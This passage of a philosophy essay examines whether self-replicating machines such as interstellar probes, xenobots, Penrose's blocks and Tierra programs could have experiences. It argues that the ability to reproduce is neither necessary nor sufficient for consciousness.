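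A NASA team took on a slightly easier problem, a 100-ton seed factory for the Moon, described in the National Space Society's *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory*. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, published in July 2026, Peter Marinko says that the NASA study assumed a closure of 90 to 96 percent, with the rest arriving from Earth as "vitamins". Each copy of a 100-ton factory would therefore need four to ten tons of imports. An interstellar probe could not rely on deliveries. If the first probe carried enough computer chips for a thousand probes, and none of its descendants could make chips, there could never be more than a thousand probes.

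Marinko argues that the missing few percent are the hardest parts to make, such as chips, precision bearings and sensors. Even wire insulation is a problem, because on Earth it is nearly always plastic, which is made from oil and so ultimately from living things. Metal is also hard to produce, because the usual ways of concentrating ore depend on gravity, water or air, and a furnace needs a heat-resistant lining that must itself be made in a furnace. Marinko also doubts that a probe would still work after tens of thousands of years in space, because we have only about 50 years' experience with such machines. Freitas's probe would travel much faster, but its seed and factory would then have to keep running for a thousand years.

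Marinko accepts that physics permits self-replicating probes, and suggests that we may not see any because they are difficult to build. Alex Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, is far more optimistic. Ellery's team has 3D-printed electric motors and identified a way to print circuits for neural networks, using materials that should be available in every star system. This is progress on two of the harder components, but it is a long way from a machine that can mine those materials and print a copy of its own printer.

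Closure also bears on whether a probe would be alive. Schwitzgebel's imaginary robot orders its parts from a factory, but a probe with full closure would make them from rock. Once the probe's factory had replaced all of its original machines, the factory might even meet Bishop and Nasuto's requirement that whatever makes a part of a living system must be a product of that system. Boden would probably still exclude it, because she thinks strong metabolism requires biochemistry. But someone who ties experience to self-production in any material would have good reason to call the factory alive.

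### What people have built

The replicators that exist are much simpler, and they depend on people to supply them with nearly finished parts. In 1957 the geneticist Lionel Penrose described wooden blocks of two shapes, A and B, which could hook together as A-B or as B-A. When he shook loose blocks in a narrow channel, they collided but never linked. If he first put in a linked A-B pair, it tilted the blocks that struck it so that they hooked together as more A-B pairs. A B-A pair produced only B-A pairs.

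The chemist Homer Jacobson soon did something similar with a model railway. Two connected cars stood on a siding, sensed which cars were passing on the main track, and switched the points so that a matching pair formed on the next siding.

In 2021, Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard put xenobots, small swimming clumps of frog cells, in a dish with many thousands of loose frog cells. The moving clumps swept loose cells into piles, and the larger piles developed into new clumps that could swim and do the same. The process usually died out quickly, but C-shaped parents, a design suggested by a computer search, kept it going for up to four generations. Xenobots metabolise, since their cells are alive and use up stored yolk. But they assemble their offspring from cells they did not make, as Penrose's pairs do with wooden blocks.

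Later robots have not come much closer to full closure. For example, the Truss Link robot that helped form a second one relied on ready-made bars and human operators.

### A probe with its replicator disabled

Suppose two of Freitas's probes are identical, with the same cameras, computers, repair robots and programs, except that a technician has cut the wire in one of them that would carry the order to build a new probe. If experience requires the ability to reproduce, only the probe with the intact wire could feel anything.

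During the voyage neither probe builds anything. The same starlight falls on their cameras, and their computers process it in the same way. If the intact probe experiences the star ahead growing brighter, a defender of the reproduction condition would have to say that the other probe has no experience, because of a wire that neither is using. The comparison doesn't assume that either probe has experiences.

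A defender could reasonably hold that an unused ability matters to experience. Integrated information theory implies that a neuron that is silent but able to fire can contribute to an experience, while one that a drug has prevented from firing cannot. But the theory counts the silent neuron because of what it could do to the rest of the system. The wire only leads out to the builders, and if no signal comes back from them, the theory gives it no weight. The defender would need another theory, on which the power to make a second thing affects how the first one feels, and it is hard to see why anyone would believe that theory without already accepting the condition.

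A better reply is that the same machinery handles reproduction and repair. In Freitas's factory the same robots make both spare parts and new probes, and he estimates that maintaining the factory for 500 years would take another 154,000 tonnes of workshops and spares, almost half the factory's own mass. If someone smashed the fabricators, the factory could no longer reproduce and would soon wear out. The meaning of "disabled" therefore matters, which is why the example involves only a wire. But if losing the ability to reproduce matters only when the ability to repair is lost too, the defender is relying on self-maintenance.

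It is also unclear what reproduces. A probe in flight cannot build another. It first has to land its seed, which then takes five centuries to grow into a factory. If experience requires being able to reproduce now, even an intact probe feels nothing on its voyage. If it is enough that the probe will eventually give rise to a new one, then whether the probe feels anything today depends on the distant future, and it would feel nothing now if an asteroid were going to destroy the factory in 700 years.

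Mules and childless people are still the stronger evidence against making reproduction a condition for experience, because they exist and nearly everyone agrees that they feel things. The usual ways of defending the condition, however, don't work for the probes. A defender can say that a mule's cells still divide, but neither probe has cells. Someone who doubts that a probe could feel anything will probably doubt it of both, so the reason must be something the probes share, such as not being alive.

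Researchers could carry out a small version of the test with xenobots. A xenobot can reproduce when it is surrounded by loose cells, but not when it is moved to clean water. It is doubtful that a clump of frog cells without neurons feels anything, but if it does, the move seems unlikely to stop the feeling.

### Replicators that sense nothing

Penrose's blocks reproduce, but they have virtually no senses. A linked pair affects a loose block only by tipping it when they collide. Suppose we sand down one pair so that it no longer tips its neighbours into place, and compare it with an intact pair. Hardly anyone would think the intact pair feels something and the sanded one does not. If neither feels anything, which is the obvious answer, then reproduction is not sufficient for experience.

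Reproduction could still be necessary for experience, but the blocks make that condition harder to justify. Giving them richer sensing or the ability to learn would give us some reason to wonder whether they felt anything, but making them reproduce faster would not.

A defender might call this kind of reproduction too simple to count. Penrose's pairs come in only two forms, so they have very little to pass on, and von Neumann would have called their reproduction trivial. Requiring richer inheritance would exclude the pairs, though perhaps not the longer chains that Penrose built later. But von Neumann's own machine would meet that requirement, and it is a pattern of squares that senses nothing beyond its tape and the squares next to it.

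### Tierra

Tom Ray's Tierra, a virtual world of self-copying programs, has much richer inheritance. *More Recent Developments* explains that the programs compete for memory and processor time, and that random errors make some copies differ from the originals. Programs that copy themselves more efficiently leave more descendants. Ray saw faster programs evolve, as well as parasites, short programs that could copy themselves only by using a neighbour's code.

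These programs reproduce and evolve in a much fuller sense than flames or wooden blocks do, but they metabolise only in Boden's weak sense. Maturana and Varela would not agree that the programs reproduce, because, as Boden explains, they distinguish self-reproduction, which involves autopoiesis, from mere self-copying.

Tierra's parasites have lost part of their ability to replicate through evolution. A parasite can copy itself only when a suitable host is nearby, although its code is the same whether or not a host is present. Anyone who thinks that these programs have experiences, and that experience requires the ability to reproduce, would have to say that a parasite stops having experiences when the only suitable host nearby is deleted.

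Boden also discusses *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game whose inhabitants, the norns, have simulated brains of about 1,000 neurons and a crude simulated body chemistry. Norns learn which foods are poisonous, and a player can reward or punish them. They can also breed, but a norn that never did would learn just as well. Such a norn would be a better candidate for experience than the most prolific program in Tierra, because it learns and treats some things as good or bad.

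Boden thinks norns neither enjoy nor suffer what happens to them, because the game only simulates a metabolism. This is a good argument that they do not metabolise in her strong sense, but their small, simple brains are a less controversial reason to doubt that they feel anything.

### Would such a probe be conscious?

Robert Lawrence Kuhn, in *When Robots Colonize the Cosmos, Will They Be Conscious?*, asks this question about self-replicating probes far more intelligent than we are, drawing on interviews for the television series *Closer to Truth*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks sees no reason a silicon machine could not be conscious, though he thinks what seems special about our own consciousness is an illusion. The neuroscientist Christof Koch expects that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the relevant relationships among a brain's neurons. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts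 that machines will say they are conscious and argue about it as well as we do. He would believe them, although he thinks no measurement could settle whether they are conscious.

Others are more cautious. John Searle allows that people might build a conscious machine, just as they have built artificial hearts, but thinks that simulating a brain would not be enough. The psychologist Warren Brown calls biology the richest basis for consciousness and leaves open whether anything else could support it. Giulio Tononi thinks that a digital copy of a person would behave exactly like the original but feel nothing. Koch supports Tononi's theory but disagrees with him here about computers. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano says that when a robot talks about its own awareness, we will have a gut feeling that it is conscious, whether or not we can know that it is.

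Kuhn then considers what five accounts of consciousness would imply about the probes.

| What consciousness is | Could an advanced probe have it? |
|---|---|
| Something entirely physical | Almost certainly |
| An extra, irreducible feature of the physical world | Unclear; it depends on whether technology can control that feature |
| A feature of every particle (panpsychism) | Probably |
| A separate, nonphysical substance (dualism) | Apparently not through technology alone |
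| The ultimate reality, from which everything else derives | Yes, as anything could |

The first answer is too confident. Digestion is physical, but a computer cannot digest anything, however intelligent it is. Similarly, consciousness could be physical but depend on something that living brains do and a probe's computers do not, as Seth and Godfrey-Smith suspect.

Kuhn's probes can reproduce, but each of the five answers would be the same for a probe that could not.

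Kuhn cares about the question because he thinks a galaxy full of probes that felt nothing would have less worth than one full of probes that had experiences. Replication does matter here, because it affects how many probes there are. Freitas suggests that a factory lasting 5,000 years could launch nine probes. If such probes had experiences, cutting the wire in the first one would mean nine fewer subjects, though it would not change what the first one felt on its way there.
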